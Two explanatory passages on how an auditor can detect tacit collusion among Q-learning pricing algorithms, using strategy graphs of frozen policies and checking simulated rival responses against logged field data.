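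An auditor who can get the firms' policies but has no reliable model of their customers can still query the frozen policies in every situation and draw a graph of which situation leads to which, as Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) do in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*. For Q-learning sellers, they find that the profit-based collusion index is strongly correlated with how many situations lead directly into the place where prices settle, and with how much the routes between situations run through a single point. These features can help an auditor rank cases by suspicion. But high profits alone don't establish punishment, so she would still have to examine how a suspected pair responds to price cuts.

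Field data can also show whether a rerun is trustworthy. If the seller logged random low prices, the auditor can compare her simulator's predicted profit from a low price with the weighted estimate of 0.42. She can also compare the rival's reactions. Suppose the rival answered 60 percent of random low prices with a cut in the field but only 20 percent in the simulation. The field result is better evidence about those cuts, so she should look for a fault in the restored rival or its inputs before simulating anything else. If the two rates agree, she has a sound reason to use the simulation for questions that one-round experiments can't test, such as what the rival would have done if the low price had lasted twenty rounds.
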